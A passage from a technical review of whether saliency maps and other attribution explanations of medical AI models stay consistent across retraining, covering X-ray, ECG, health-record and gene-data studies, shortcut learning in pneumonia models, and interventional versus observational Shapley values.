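The closest study to a replication used arm and hand X-rays. In *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (2024), Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues applied the same four criteria, including agreement between retrained networks and between architectures, to six of the methods. They used intersection over union as their measure, which is the area two highlighted regions share divided by the total area they cover. The human baseline was 0.613, the agreement among three radiologists who had drawn boxes around the abnormalities.

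Agreement between retrained networks ranged from 0.427 for SmoothGrad to 0.551 for integrated gradients. Agreement between architectures ranged from 0.250 for SmoothGrad to 0.502 for XRAI. All the methods scored below the radiologists' 0.613, which the paper counts as a failure. But 0.551 is not far below that, and the radiologists were marking visible abnormalities such as fractures and metal implants, while a heatmap has to show whatever its network used, which could include other parts of the image.

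SmoothGrad was again the least repeatable method. Integrated gradients was the most repeatable here, although it had failed all of Arun and colleagues' tests, so a method's rank on one dataset does not reliably predict its rank on another.

The pass/fail results also changed between the project's conference abstract and its journal paper. In the abstract, *Can We Trust Saliency Maps to “Explain” Deep Learning Algorithms*, Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2023) reported that four of the six methods passed for repeatability. They used InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121 and a test set of 1,276 images from MURA, a public collection of 40,561 X-rays. XRAI failed the random-weights test in the abstract but passed it in the journal paper. The similarity scores are more informative than the pass/fail results in this literature, which depend heavily on the chosen threshold.

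Another chest X-ray study, *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics*, trained each of three models five times on the CheXpert dataset, changing only the random starting weights. The overlap between the brightest parts of the heatmaps and the regions that experts had marked varied substantially from run to run. Accuracy also varied substantially, so the models differed in quality as well as in their explanations. The result is still relevant to a developer who trains a network once and reports that its heatmaps match the experts' markings, because different starting weights might have given a different result.

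### Transformers and fine-tuned models

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another, are now common in medical imaging, but the clearest evidence on retraining them comes from non-medical images. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) trained transformers in several set-ups, using three random seeds and identical data within each. It sorts the results into three patterns: aligned explainability, inverted explainability and unexplainability. In one set-up, each seed produced a different pattern. The training data made some patterns more likely than others but did not determine which one appeared, and in a set-up that favoured the aligned pattern, one seed in three still led to the inverted one. The pattern also changed with the seed in transformers trained as ordinary classifiers.

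These experiments used three seeds per set-up, which is too few to estimate the probability of each pattern. Their results still suggest that replacing a convolutional network with a transformer is unlikely to remove the problem, though a direct test on X-rays or scans would be much better evidence.

Explanations can also change when a model is fine-tuned, which hospitals and companies often do instead of training one from scratch. *Position* (2026), a position paper, describes a network that recognises COVID-19 pneumonia and whose Grad-CAM map highlights hazy areas in both lungs. After further training on a specific task, the network classifies just as well, but the map emphasises other regions. The paper uses this case to argue that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the attribution method. The measurements above support this argument, since C was twice as high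 with SHAP as with integrated gradients on the same oedema networks, and the similarity of two networks' maps in the pneumonia study ranged from 0.27 to 0.84 depending on the method.

### Summaries by region

If single pixels are noisy, scoring larger regions should help. The glaucoma study mentioned earlier, *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, tested this on retinal photographs. It divided each image into seven parts: six sectors of the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and the background. Each part's score was its share of the brightest pixels in the heatmap. The researchers trained five networks for each of four architectures and compared the sector scores for 148 test images.

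For the VGG19 and InceptionV3 architectures, the median rank correlation between networks was mostly between 0 and 0.25. Correlations between a trained network and one with random weights were up to about 0.25, so many of these retrained pairs agreed no better than that. ResNet50 and Xception had higher correlations, some above 0.5. Each of the five networks was trained on a different selection of images, and any two selections shared about three quarters of their images, so differences in the data may have caused part of the disagreement. The researchers suspect redundancy, as with the two identical lab values. Several parts of the retina may distinguish glaucoma equally well, in which case each network can learn to use a different one.

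Scoring regions was evidently not enough to make explanations agree for individual patients. Studies that also average over patients report much steadier results. *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning* trained networks 20 times to recognise age group and sex from brain scans, each time with a new random sample of 10,000 training scans. It reports robust estimates of each brain region's relevance to the classification, even though both the patients and the seed changed between runs.

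In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) used summaries of this kind to build OSCAR, a method for detecting whether a model uses a patient characteristic such as sex as a shortcut. In their X-ray experiment, almost all the women in the training data had fluid around the lungs and almost none of the men did. They trained one network on these skewed data, a second on balanced data, and a third to recognise sex.

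OSCAR turns each network's heatmaps into a single ranking of regions:

1. Divide every test image into the same blocks, for example squares of 16 by 16 pixels.
2. Average the attributions within each block, and rank the blocks of that image from most to least important.
3. Take each block's median rank over all 1,000 test images.

It then calculates the partial correlation between the skewed network's ranking and the sex network's ranking, controlling for the balanced network's ranking. A high value suggests that the skewed network relies on the same regions as a network that recognises sex. On X-rays, this correlation was between 0.90 and 0.92 for ResNet50, regardless of how the image was divided, and between 0.76 and 0.80 for InceptionV3.

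Retraining all three networks with new seeds changed these correlations only slightly. Achara and colleagues give three reasons why the summary varies less than the heatmaps. Averaging within a block cancels noise between neighbouring pixels, ranking removes differences in scale between networks, and the statistical comparison uses a short list of regions instead of thousands of pixels.

The median over patients probably matters at least as much. Suppose retraining moves a block up or down the ranking by a random amount, typically 20 places, independently in each patient. Over 1,000 patients these moves largely cancel, and the median typically moves by less than one place. If the new network ranks the block 20 places lower in every patient, the median falls by 20. The median thus filters out changes that differ from patient to patient and keeps those that affect everyone, while a doctor looking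 at one patient's heatmap sees both.

A summary could also be stable because it never responds to anything, as XRAI may have been in part. OSCAR's summary did respond. When the researchers made the X-ray training data more balanced, so that sex was a less reliable shortcut to the diagnosis, the partial correlation fell towards zero. It stayed much the same when only the seed changed.

The evidence on seeds has two weaknesses. First, the paper's abstract describes the correlations as stable across seeds without restricting this to any dataset, but the plotted results for several seeds come from photographs of celebrities' faces, labelled by hair colour, with no equivalent plot for X-rays or brain scans. Second, the shortcut in the main experiments was very strong. It fitted 99.5 per cent of the skewed network's training images, so nearly every run would have learned it, whatever the seed.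 When a shortcut is weaker, chance has more effect on how much a model relies on it. The kidney-injury models, for example, depended on hospital routine to different degrees, and a summary of such models might vary more from seed to seed.

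## What retraining experiments found on ECGs, health records and molecular data

Arends and colleagues trained 90 networks on ECGs and applied 12 attribution methods to all of them. This gives a much firmer estimate of how well explanations agree after retraining than the X-ray studies do, since each of those used only a handful of trained networks, sometimes a single pair. The team also tested whether the attribution maps depended on the networks at all, and the most repeatable method partly failed that test.

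### Ninety ECG networks

An ECG records the heart's electrical activity from several directions, called leads. The University Medical Center Utrecht had 873,710 ten-second recordings from 192,257 patients. The researchers used only the median beat, a representative heartbeat that the recording software computes from the ten seconds.

They chose nine common findings, including sinus rhythm (the normal rhythm), atrial fibrillation and first-degree atrioventricular block, in which the signal travels too slowly from the heart's upper chambers to the lower ones. For each finding, they trained ten networks on the same data with different random starting weights. The mean AUC was above 0.95 for every finding. They then made a map of each of the 1,351 test ECGs with every network and method, about 1.5 million maps in all. For each ECG, they correlated the maps from networks trained on the same finding.

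SmoothGrad maps had the highest average correlation between networks, 0.82, and Guided Grad-CAM maps had the lowest, 0.29. Most other methods were between 0.41 and 0.65. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one network's map that another's accounts for. It is about two thirds for SmoothGrad, 8 per cent for Guided Grad-CAM, and 17 to 42 per cent for most other methods. Guided Grad-CAM involves no random sampling, so its low agreement must come from differences between the networks.

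The correlation depended much less on the ECG finding than on the explanation method. Averaged over all methods, it was 0.62 for first-degree atrioventricular block, 0.57 for sinus rhythm, and 0.54 for both low QRS voltage and left ventricular hypertrophy (a thickened heart muscle). The gap of 0.08 is too small to support a firm conclusion, but this order may arise because atrioventricular block lengthens one interval in the heartbeat, while low voltage and hypertrophy change the height of the main spike in many leads, so different networks can measure it in different leads.

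Arends and colleagues consider the sinus rhythm result especially informative, because only a few segments of the ECG should matter for such a simple task. A few large peaks dominate a Pearson correlation, so a value of 0.57 suggests that the networks often put their highest peaks in different places. The paper's discussion also gives an overall average of 0.52, which may come from a different calculation, because the correlations for the nine findings all lie between 0.54 and 0.62.

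These averages are limited in two ways as a guide to what a doctor would see. First, most of the maps explain why a network ruled a finding out. For example, only 88 of the 1,351 test ECGs showed atrial fibrillation, and agreement on those 88 could be higher or lower than the average. Second, the main spike probably falls in about the same place in every median beat, so maps of different patients might also correlate, and part of a correlation of 0.5 may not be specific to the patient.

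### Stability and fidelity

Arends and colleagues repeated the random-weights test from the X-ray studies on one network for atrial fibrillation, replacing its weights with random values layer by layer. For most methods, the correlation with the original map fell to nearly zero. For plain gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, it fell more slowly and stayed above zero even when every weight was random. The maps from SmoothGrad, the most stable method across seeds, therefore depended only partly on what the model had learned.

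A simple model shows how this can raise stability. Suppose each trained network's map is the sum of three unrelated parts:

$$\text{map}_k = a + l + u_k$$

Here $a$ is a pattern that the ECG and the architecture produce in any network, even an untrained one, $l$ reflects what all the trained networks have learned in common, and $u_k$ is specific to network $k$. If $A$ and $L$ are the shares of the map's variance that come from $a$ and $l$, the correlation between two trained networks' maps is $A + L$. The correlation between a trained network's map and a fully randomised network's map is $A$, provided that $a$ makes up the same share of both.

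If SmoothGrad's correlation after randomisation were 0.30, for instance, then 0.30 of its 0.82 would be unrelated to training and the other 0.52 would reflect shared learning. A method that returned the same drawing of a heartbeat for every network would be perfectly stable, with an $A$ of 1, but would explain nothing about the networks.

SmoothGrad did better in a test of whether the maps marked inputs that the networks' performance depended on. The researchers replaced the 1 per cent of data points with the highest attributions, ran the network again, and repeated this until they had replaced 30 per cent. They interpolated each new value from neighbouring points and added a little noise. When they used SmoothGrad to choose the points, the AUROC fell to about 0.50, which is no better than guessing. It fell to about 0.65 with plain gradients, gradient times input and DeepLiftSHAP (a SHAP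 approximation for networks), and to about 0.75 with most other methods. With Grad-CAM it was still 0.92.

The two results for SmoothGrad are compatible. Nearly all the information in a heartbeat is in its waves, and the stretches between them are almost flat. A map that marked the steepest parts of the trace without using the network might do well in the replacement test, because flattening the waves would harm any classifier's performance. SmoothGrad's maps may combine a real signal from the network with an outline of the waves.

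The researchers replaced points by interpolation, which may also favour some methods. Interpolation almost restores an isolated point but erases a whole wave if the map marks a continuous stretch, as smoother maps tend to do. This can't fully explain the results, though, because Grad-CAM also marks continuous stretches, and replacing the points it marked did the least harm.

Low stability does not imply low fidelity either. In the earlier example of two identical lab values, each run's attributions described its own model exactly but differed from the other run's. A study therefore has to measure both stability across seeds and fidelity to each network. Two networks can both have an AUROC above 0.95 without being functionally equivalent. Arends and colleagues assume this equivalence when they argue that their networks should have had similar maps because functionally equivalent models should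 have similar attributions.

### Health records

Explanations of health-record models vary widely in consistency from one task to another. *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations* (Watson, Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2022) reports a $C$ of 0.02 with SHAP for a network that predicts death from intensive-care records, but 0.59 and 0.53 for two smaller networks trained on diabetes records. The intensive-care network's performance also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points around a mean of 78, so its explanations may have differed partly because some runs were better than others.

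Retraining can produce much larger differences in performance. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* describes mortality models trained from scratch several times on each of four intensive-care databases. On the MIMIC database, four of five runs reached an AUROC of about 0.93 and the fifth only 0.61. One run in four failed on each of two other databases, eICU and HiRID, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.71, where the successful runs reached about 0.95 and 0.97. In the failed runs, the network had learned to predict the average outcome for everyone. No run failed on the Amsterdam database, where deaths were most common, at 17 per cent of patients. Starting from a network already trained on MIMIC prevented the failures.

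A researcher comparing explanations between seeds first has to remove runs in which the network gives every patient the same risk. The attributions from such a run are close to zero, and they differ from those of the other runs because training failed, not because equally good models work differently. Average performance can hide this problem. The five MIMIC runs average about 0.87, but none of them scored close to that.

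Several clinical papers report much steadier explanations than these. *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* used a support vector machine and data from 165 children. It drew 100 bootstrap samples, random samples of the same size in which some children appear more than once and others not at all, and ranked the features in each by average absolute SHAP value. The five most important features, including two blood markers of inflammation and tissue damage, each ranked in the top five in at least 98 of the 100 samples. *Unraveling immune-inflammation-aging network interactions* modelled the risk of lasting nerve pain after shingles, and the importance of age varied by only about 2 per cent over 100 random splits of the data.

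This stability concerns average importance over many patients, which can be steady even when individual explanations are not, as the OSCAR experiments on X-rays suggested. It may also be weak evidence about retraining, because the pneumonia study describes computing SHAP values for every bootstrap sample but doesn't mention refitting the support vector machine. If the model stayed the same, the test only measured the effect of choosing different children to explain.

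However, simpler models are not always stable across seeds. Vos, van Eijk and colleagues (2024) report in *Stabilizing Machine Learning for Reproducible and Explainable Results* that the choice of seed affected both the accuracy and the feature importance of a generic machine-learning model. They applied their code to nine public datasets.

Some newer tools for explaining clinical models are themselves trained networks, which adds another source of randomness. A sparse autoencoder, for example, learns to break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) applied one to a model that processes a patient's record as a sequence of events. Only 21 per cent of the features recurred across three random seeds, and the paper warns against treating individual features as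 robust biomarkers.

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) kept a model of intensive-care mortality fixed and retrained only the tool that explained it. The learned features had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 between seeds, compared with 0.03 for random features. A later stage of the tool ranks the features by importance for each prediction, and its rankings had a rank correlation of 0.87 between seeds when the features stayed fixed. We cannot tell which tool is more repeatable by comparing the 0.72 with the 21 per cent, because the first is an average similarity and the second is the share of features with a similarity above 0.7. But both results show that an explanation can change when the clinical model does not, much as it can with explainer noise.

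### Rankings of proteins, lipids and metabolites

Laboratories use attributions to choose which molecules to study next, so an unstable ranking can lead them to study the wrong ones. In *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025) studied this problem using lab-grown human lung-cancer cells, some infected with influenza. One dataset had 60 samples and the other 120, each with measurements of thousands of proteins and hundreds of smaller molecules. Their network had a separate branch for each type of molecule and combined the branches before making a prediction.

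They trained the network ten times in each set-up and ranked the molecules by average absolute SHAP value. Every training step used all the samples, so the differences between runs came from the starting weights and dropout, not the order of examples. The molecules with the best average ranks were usually near the top of the 351 ranks but sometimes fell towards the middle. Others ranked low in most runs and very high in a few, so a team that trained the network only once could have selected one of these by chance. According to the paper, a molecule flagged as most important in one run can rank below the median in another.

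The design of the network also affected the rankings. Claborne and colleagues added up to 4,000 columns of random numbers to the metabolite data and found that the more columns they added, the less the new rankings of the real molecules agreed with the original ones. In one set-up, they limited this loss of agreement by enlarging the metabolite branch and shrinking the protein branch as the noise increased, but the network's predictions got worse. When the protein branch started with layers of 512 units instead of 128, the rankings were more stable if the layer sizes were left alone. Adjusting layer sizes is therefore not a dependable way to control stability, and a more stable ranking can come from a model that predicts less accurately.

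Claborne and colleagues also checked whether the top-ranked molecules were useful for prediction. In every run, the networks correctly classified all the held-out samples as infected or uninfected cells. A random forest trained on only the top 10 per cent of molecules still had a high AUC, although it fell below 1 in a quarter to a half of the runs, depending on how the network combined its branches. Many different sets of molecules may carry enough information for the task, so predicting well from one set doesn't show that it is the right one. The perfect scores are also weak evidence that the networks were equally good, since a dataset of 60 samples leaves very few for testing.

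### Cancer genes when the patients also change

Zuo, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods*, tested six explanation methods on networks that predict survival from gene activity in tumours. They used 2,000 genes and 6,248 samples from 15 types of cancer. For each cancer, they trained 50 networks by repeating five-fold cross-validation ten times. They then listed the 100 most important genes for each network and used the Kuncheva index to compare the lists.

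DeepSHAP, which approximates SHAP values by passing differences from a reference input back through the network, was the most stable method overall. Its median index was above 0.41 for lower-grade glioma, a brain tumour. When each list contains 100 genes chosen from 2,000, an index of 0.41 means two lists share about 44 genes, compared with five by chance. Permutation importance, which shuffles one gene's values between patients and measures how much worse the predictions get, had a median index of about 0.02, equivalent to about seven shared genes.

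Each network was trained on a different selection of patients, so the disagreement in these figures reflects both the change of patients and the randomness of training. If Zuo and colleagues had kept the patients fixed, their lists would probably have agreed better, as the feature rankings in *The Attribution Impossibility* did with a single split, but nobody can calculate how much better from the published index.

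The networks were also not very accurate. Their median C-index was 0.622. The C-index is the proportion of comparable pairs of patients whose survival times the model puts in the right order, and guessing would give 0.5. In some of the cancers with better predictions, the more accurate networks also had more stable gene lists, but this link was weak or absent in several cancers with worse predictions.

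Zuo and colleagues propose stability as a practical proxy for biological validity. Their main evidence is that more stable explanations contained more prognostic genes, even after adjusting for the network's accuracy. They counted a gene as prognostic if its activity alone had a statistically significant association with survival. But an analyst could rank genes by this association without training a network. That list would contain many prognostic genes and would probably be fairly stable, because strong associations recur in most samples of patients, but it would not reflect how any network makes its predictions. Stability and prognostic genes may be correlated simply because both increase with the strength of these associations in each cancer.

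Another of their results counts against using stability in this way. Layer-wise relevance propagation picked the genes with the most support in four cancer and drug databases, but it ranked only third for stability. Database support is an imperfect measure of validity too, because it favours heavily studied genes.

### A more stable result on gene data

Gene rankings can stay similar when a model is retrained. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports the standard deviation of each gene's percentile rank between seeds, where 0 is the top gene and 1 the bottom, in data on the response to interferon-beta, an immune signalling protein. This standard deviation would be about 0.28 if the seeds produced unrelated rankings. The median over the genes in each group was between 0.05 and 0.13 for ordinary integrated gradients and between 0.12 and 0.19 for DeepSHAP.

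The paper calls the rankings reproducible, and they are far from random, but whether they are reproducible enough depends on their use. A standard deviation of 0.10 in a ranking of 2,000 genes is 200 places, so a gene near the boundary of a top-100 list could easily drop out after retraining. Such shifts would matter much less to a laboratory that only wanted to separate the upper half of the ranking from the lower half.

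### Results on different measures

The following table shows results for several types of data. Scores on different measures cannot be ranked against each other, because a $C$ of 0.4, a Kuncheva index of 0.4 and a Pearson correlation of 0.4 represent different kinds of agreement.

| Data | What changed | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, oedema | Seed and image order | $C$ | 0.33 with SHAP, 0.17 with integrated gradients | Watson and colleagues, 2021 |
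| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | One retrained copy | Structural similarity | 0.27 to 0.84, depending on the method | Arun and colleagues |
| ECGs, nine findings | Starting weights | Pearson correlation | 0.29 to 0.82, depending on the method | Arends and colleagues |
| Intensive-care records | Seed or training order | $C$ with SHAP | 0.02 | Watson and colleagues, 2022 |
| Diabetes records, two tasks | Seed or training order | $C$ with SHAP | 0.59 and 0.53 | Watson and colleagues, 2022 |
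| Molecules in infected cells | Starting weights and dropout | Rank by SHAP value | Most important in one run, below the median in another | Claborne and colleagues |
| Gene activity in tumours | Patients and training randomness | Kuncheva index, top 100 genes | About 0.02 for permutation importance, above 0.41 for DeepSHAP in one cancer | Zuo and colleagues |
| Interferon-beta gene data | Seed | Standard deviation of percentile rank | 0.05 to 0.19, against 0.28 by chance | *Causal Integrated Gradients* |

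Even rows with the same measure may not be directly comparable, because a logistic regression should learn more easily from the 24 features of the diabetes records than from the pixels of an X-ray. The diabetes explanations were still harder to tell apart, so they were probably more alike than the X-ray heatmaps.

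## What unstable explanations show about the model

Explanations changed after retraining in nearly every experiment so far, though by very different amounts. Watson and colleagues see this as a reason to distrust the networks themselves. Their argument has five steps:

1. A trustworthy clinical model bases its predictions on the causes or true signs of a disease.
2. These do not depend on the random seed.
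3. A model that had captured them would therefore keep its explanation after retraining.
4. The explanations of deep networks change after retraining.
5. So these networks have not captured the true signs, or they rely at least partly on shortcuts.

The paper is more cautious in some places, where it claims only that the networks might be relying on spurious correlations.

Steps 1 and 2 are reasonable, although "causes" is a loose word here, because a diagnostic model looks for effects of the disease, such as the white haze that fluid in the lungs produces on an X-ray. Step 4 has exceptions. *Explainability from Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction* (2026) compared three seeds for each of two models of how immune-cell receptors bind to protein fragments, and describes the explanations as similar across seeds. But the argument mostly depends on step 3 and on the inference from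 it to shortcuts.

### A shortcut in pneumonia models

The best-known example of a shortcut in chest X-rays comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and kept X-rays from a third, in Indiana, for testing. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images but 1.2 per cent of the NIH images. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set.

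| Test X-rays | AUC of the network trained on both hospitals |
|---|---|
| Both hospitals together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

Knowing which hospital a patient came from doesn't help rank patients within one hospital. The first row therefore greatly overstates how well the network recognised pneumonia. The network did about as well in Indiana as at Mount Sinai.

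Zech and colleagues then built five training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. Each set had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and 5 per cent of patients overall had pneumonia. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network's AUC was 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, the shortcut raised the AUC to 0.899 on the two hospitals but lowered it to 0.641 in Indiana.

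Another network, trained to recognise the hospital, was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Watson and colleagues mistakenly attribute these heatmaps to a pneumonia model with an AUC of 0.773. That AUC belongs to a pneumonia network trained only on NIH images, so the network had no second hospital to learn from. Their general point still holds, because the five training sets show that pneumonia networks do use differences between hospitals.

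### Why sound models can have different explanations

Pulmonary oedema can show on an X-ray as haze around the centre of the lungs, thin lines near their edges, or fluid at their base. If any one of these signs is enough to recognise most cases, one network may give more weight to the haze and another to the lines, just as two models can weight haemoglobin and haematocrit differently. Both networks would be using real signs of oedema and would satisfy step 1, but faithful explanations of them would have to differ.

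Watson and colleagues could reply that they want a model that has learnt "the entire set of causal links present in the data", and that the data would determine which signs such a model used. This is partly right, because for a given population every possible X-ray has one correct probability of oedema, and two networks that had both learnt these probabilities would agree on every realistic image. But no finite training set is enough for a network to learn them exactly, and common attribution methods also depend on how a network responds to unrealistic images. The correct probabilities for the training population also reflect any shortcut in the data. A model that had learnt the correct probabilities for the combined pneumonia data would use the hospital as a predictor after every retraining.

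The experiments on handwritten digits also count against the argument that low consistency is a sign of shortcuts. If it were, the digit networks should rely on shortcuts more than the X-ray networks do. But digit images have no hospital markers, and their SHAP values changed mainly in the parts of the image needed to tell the digits apart.

Attributions do not estimate causes. Zech and colleagues mention that many X-rays labelled with pneumothorax show the chest tube inserted to treat it, so a network could learn to look for the tube. The tube would then have a high attribution, and editing it out of the image would lower the predicted risk, but taking it out of the patient could make the pneumothorax worse. The attribution correctly describes the network, but a doctor who read it causally would get the relationship between tube and disease backwards.

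### Why stable explanations can hide a shortcut

The argument also fails in the other direction, because a model can rely on a shortcut and have perfectly stable explanations. Suppose a team fits a logistic regression to the combined pneumonia data with the hospital as its only input. The fitting problem is convex, so every run that converges gives Mount Sinai the same weight, about 3.75 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds of pneumonia by about 43. The AUC is 0.861 and $C$ is 1.

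The support vector machine's high consistency on digits therefore shows at most that retraining would give the same answer, not that a support vector machine would use the right features on X-rays.

Comparing explanations across seeds may reveal a shortcut that some retrained copies use more than others, as hospital routine appeared to be in the kidney-injury networks. The comparison will miss a shortcut that every good model has to use, which D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure. The hospital appears to be such a shortcut in the pneumonia data.

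Unstable explanations would be good evidence of shortcuts if they were much more common in models that use shortcuts than in models that don't. Watson and colleagues did not compare the two, but they report that some of the differences between the oedema networks' explanations were in the background of the images. These are more worrying than differences over the lungs because the background should contain no sign of oedema. Even in the background, though, a nonzero attribution may reflect how the network reacts to artificial inputs rather than what it uses in real patients.

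### Whether the models or the attribution methods are at fault

Watson and colleagues conclude that the models cause the instability. Arends and colleagues found the same kind of instability in ECG networks but concluded that the attribution methods are unreliable. They also suggest, however, that different starting weights lead to "different, but equally valid, internal representations". If so, at least some of the disagreement between explanations comes from real differences between the networks.

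Watson and colleagues reason that if the explanations are faithful to the models, any inconsistency must come from the models. That is roughly right for a method without random sampling, but it requires evidence that the explanations are faithful. They calculated infidelity, sensitivity and explanation accuracy, and found only weak correlations between $C$ and the first two.

Low infidelity makes it unlikely that an explanation is unrelated to the network, but only for the kinds of input change the researcher tried. In the example of the two models with identical lab values, run A has weights of 1.1 and −0.1, and run B has weights of 0.1 and 0.9. If the researcher raises both lab values by 1, both models' predictions rise by 1.0, as both sets of weights predict, so infidelity would be zero even if the two explanations were swapped. Raising only the second value by 1 would expose the swap,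 because run B's prediction rises by 0.9 while run A's weights predict a fall of 0.1. However, this test uses a patient whose two lab values differ, which could not occur in the training data.

Sensitivity is even less informative on this question. The weights of a linear model are the same for every patient, so both runs have a sensitivity of zero even though they disagree completely. Explanation accuracy measures how well a new classifier can predict the original label from the attributions alone. Integrated gradients multiply the gradient by each pixel's distance from the reference input. With a black reference, the map of a white digit on a black background can therefore keep the digit's outline whatever the network has learnt, and the new classifier could predict the label from that outline.

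None of these measures involves the disease. If a logistic regression used only the hospital to make its predictions, an explanation that attributed them entirely to the hospital would have perfect fidelity.

Separate evidence counts against some of the attribution methods. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) compared attributions from ECG classifiers for four conditions with the parts of the heartbeat that diagnostic guidelines refer to. Integrated gradients, DeepSHAP and several related methods followed the height of the waves in all four conditions, including two that doctors recognise from low, nearly flat stretches of the trace. The formula for integrated gradients can produce this by itself. With a flat line at zero as the reference input, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is almost zero wherever the trace is flat, so a flat stretch would get almost no attribution even if the network measured its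 length perfectly. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which lack this factor, shifted more towards the guideline regions from one condition to another.

*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) makes a more general argument from language models. It uses ten copies fine-tuned with different seeds to test whether the top-scoring word tends to be of a certain type or in a certain position. If such preferences came only from the model, every attribution method would show the same ones for the same model and seed. The methods differ, so at least some of them must add preferences of their own. This is a good argument against blaming the model alone, but differences between methods are not always errors, since SHAP and integrated gradients define a contribution differently.

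SHAP always gives a fixed logistic regression the same explanation, so the variation that Bensmail found with it had to come from differences between the models. The explanation method still affects how large that variation looks, so the result doesn't show that the variation was large enough to matter to patients.

An attribution method is at fault if its map misdescribes the network it is applied to, and a network is at fault if it uses something it shouldn't. Two networks can have different explanations without either fault, so calling the method or a network faulty requires a further test.

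### True to the model or true to the data

Part of this dispute is about what an explanation is supposed to describe. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, distinguish two versions of the Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in missing features:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big], \qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

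The interventional version, on the left, sets the known features to the patient's values and draws the others from the whole population, even if the resulting combination is impossible. The observational version, on the right, draws the others only from patients who share the known values. Interventional values describe what the model does with each input, so Chen and colleagues call them true to the model. Observational values also reflect how the features vary together, which makes them true to the data.

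Much depends on this choice in the two lab models. When both lab values are 2, both models predict 2.0. In the observational version, learning either lab value reveals the other, so whichever comes first gets all the credit for the prediction. Averaging over the two orders gives each one a credit of 1.0.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley values | (2.2, −0.2) | (0.2, 1.8) |
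| Observational Shapley values | (1.0, 1.0) | (1.0, 1.0) |
| Prediction if the second value becomes 0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

The observational explanations are identical. Any two models that agree on every realistic patient have the same exact observational values, because the calculation uses only realistic inputs. Using these explanations removes the disagreement between the runs, but it also hides the fact that an error in the second lab value would ruin run B's prediction and hardly affect run A's.

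Chen and colleagues argue that the right version depends on the purpose. They used survey data from 25,535 people to fit a linear model that predicted death within five years without using body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional value of zero, as an unused feature should, but its observational value was nonzero because it is correlated with waist circumference and other features the model did use. That would be a serious drawback for someone checking whether a model uses a hospital's marker, since the marker could get credit even if the model ignored it.

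In a second experiment, they explained a model of loan defaults and replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they used the interventional ranking. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs an explanation of the model the bank uses.

The observational version did better in an experiment on finding causal genes. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, chose 40 of them at random as causes, and simulated a drug response from those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that gives many features a weight of exactly zero. A lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, so the interventional ranking missed causal genes whenever the lasso kept the wrong one. The observational ranking divided importance among the correlated genes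 and recovered more of the 40.

Watson and colleagues acknowledge that fidelity measures are faithful to the model and not to the data, and they treat this as a weakness. But integrated gradients and SHAP, as usually implemented, are also meant to be faithful to the model. To argue from instability is to expect explanations of particular networks to behave like descriptions of the disease.

Being true to the data would not be enough either, because the link between Mount Sinai and pneumonia is in the data, and an observational explanation would reflect it faithfully. The reliability score that Thackshanaramana proposes has the same problem. It measures how consistently explanations reflect the signal in the data across models with the same predictions, but those models can all rely on the same shortcut. In the gene experiment, the researchers knew which genes were causes only because they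 had chosen them.

The retraining experiments do show that an attribution from one network is weak evidence about the disease, because an equally accurate network might have produced a different attribution. They also show that accuracy on patients from the same source as the training data doesn't establish which features a network uses. Both points hold whether the networks rely on true signs of disease or on shortcuts, so other tests are needed to distinguish between the two.

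### Telling redundant signs from shortcuts

The most direct test is to alter only one feature of the image, which D'Amour and colleagues call a contrastive evaluation. If covering the metal token changes a pneumonia prediction, the network uses the token, which is not a sign of disease. When two signs are redundant and the network can rely on either, its prediction may barely change when researchers remove one but change greatly when they remove both, so they have to remove signs together as well as singly.

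DeGrave and Janizek used this approach on networks that detected COVID-19. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. The researchers also transformed the images with generative models and edited them by hand. An edited image may be unlike any real X-ray, so the network's reaction could be an artefact of the edit. A similar edit to an irrelevant part of the image would give a baseline for comparison.

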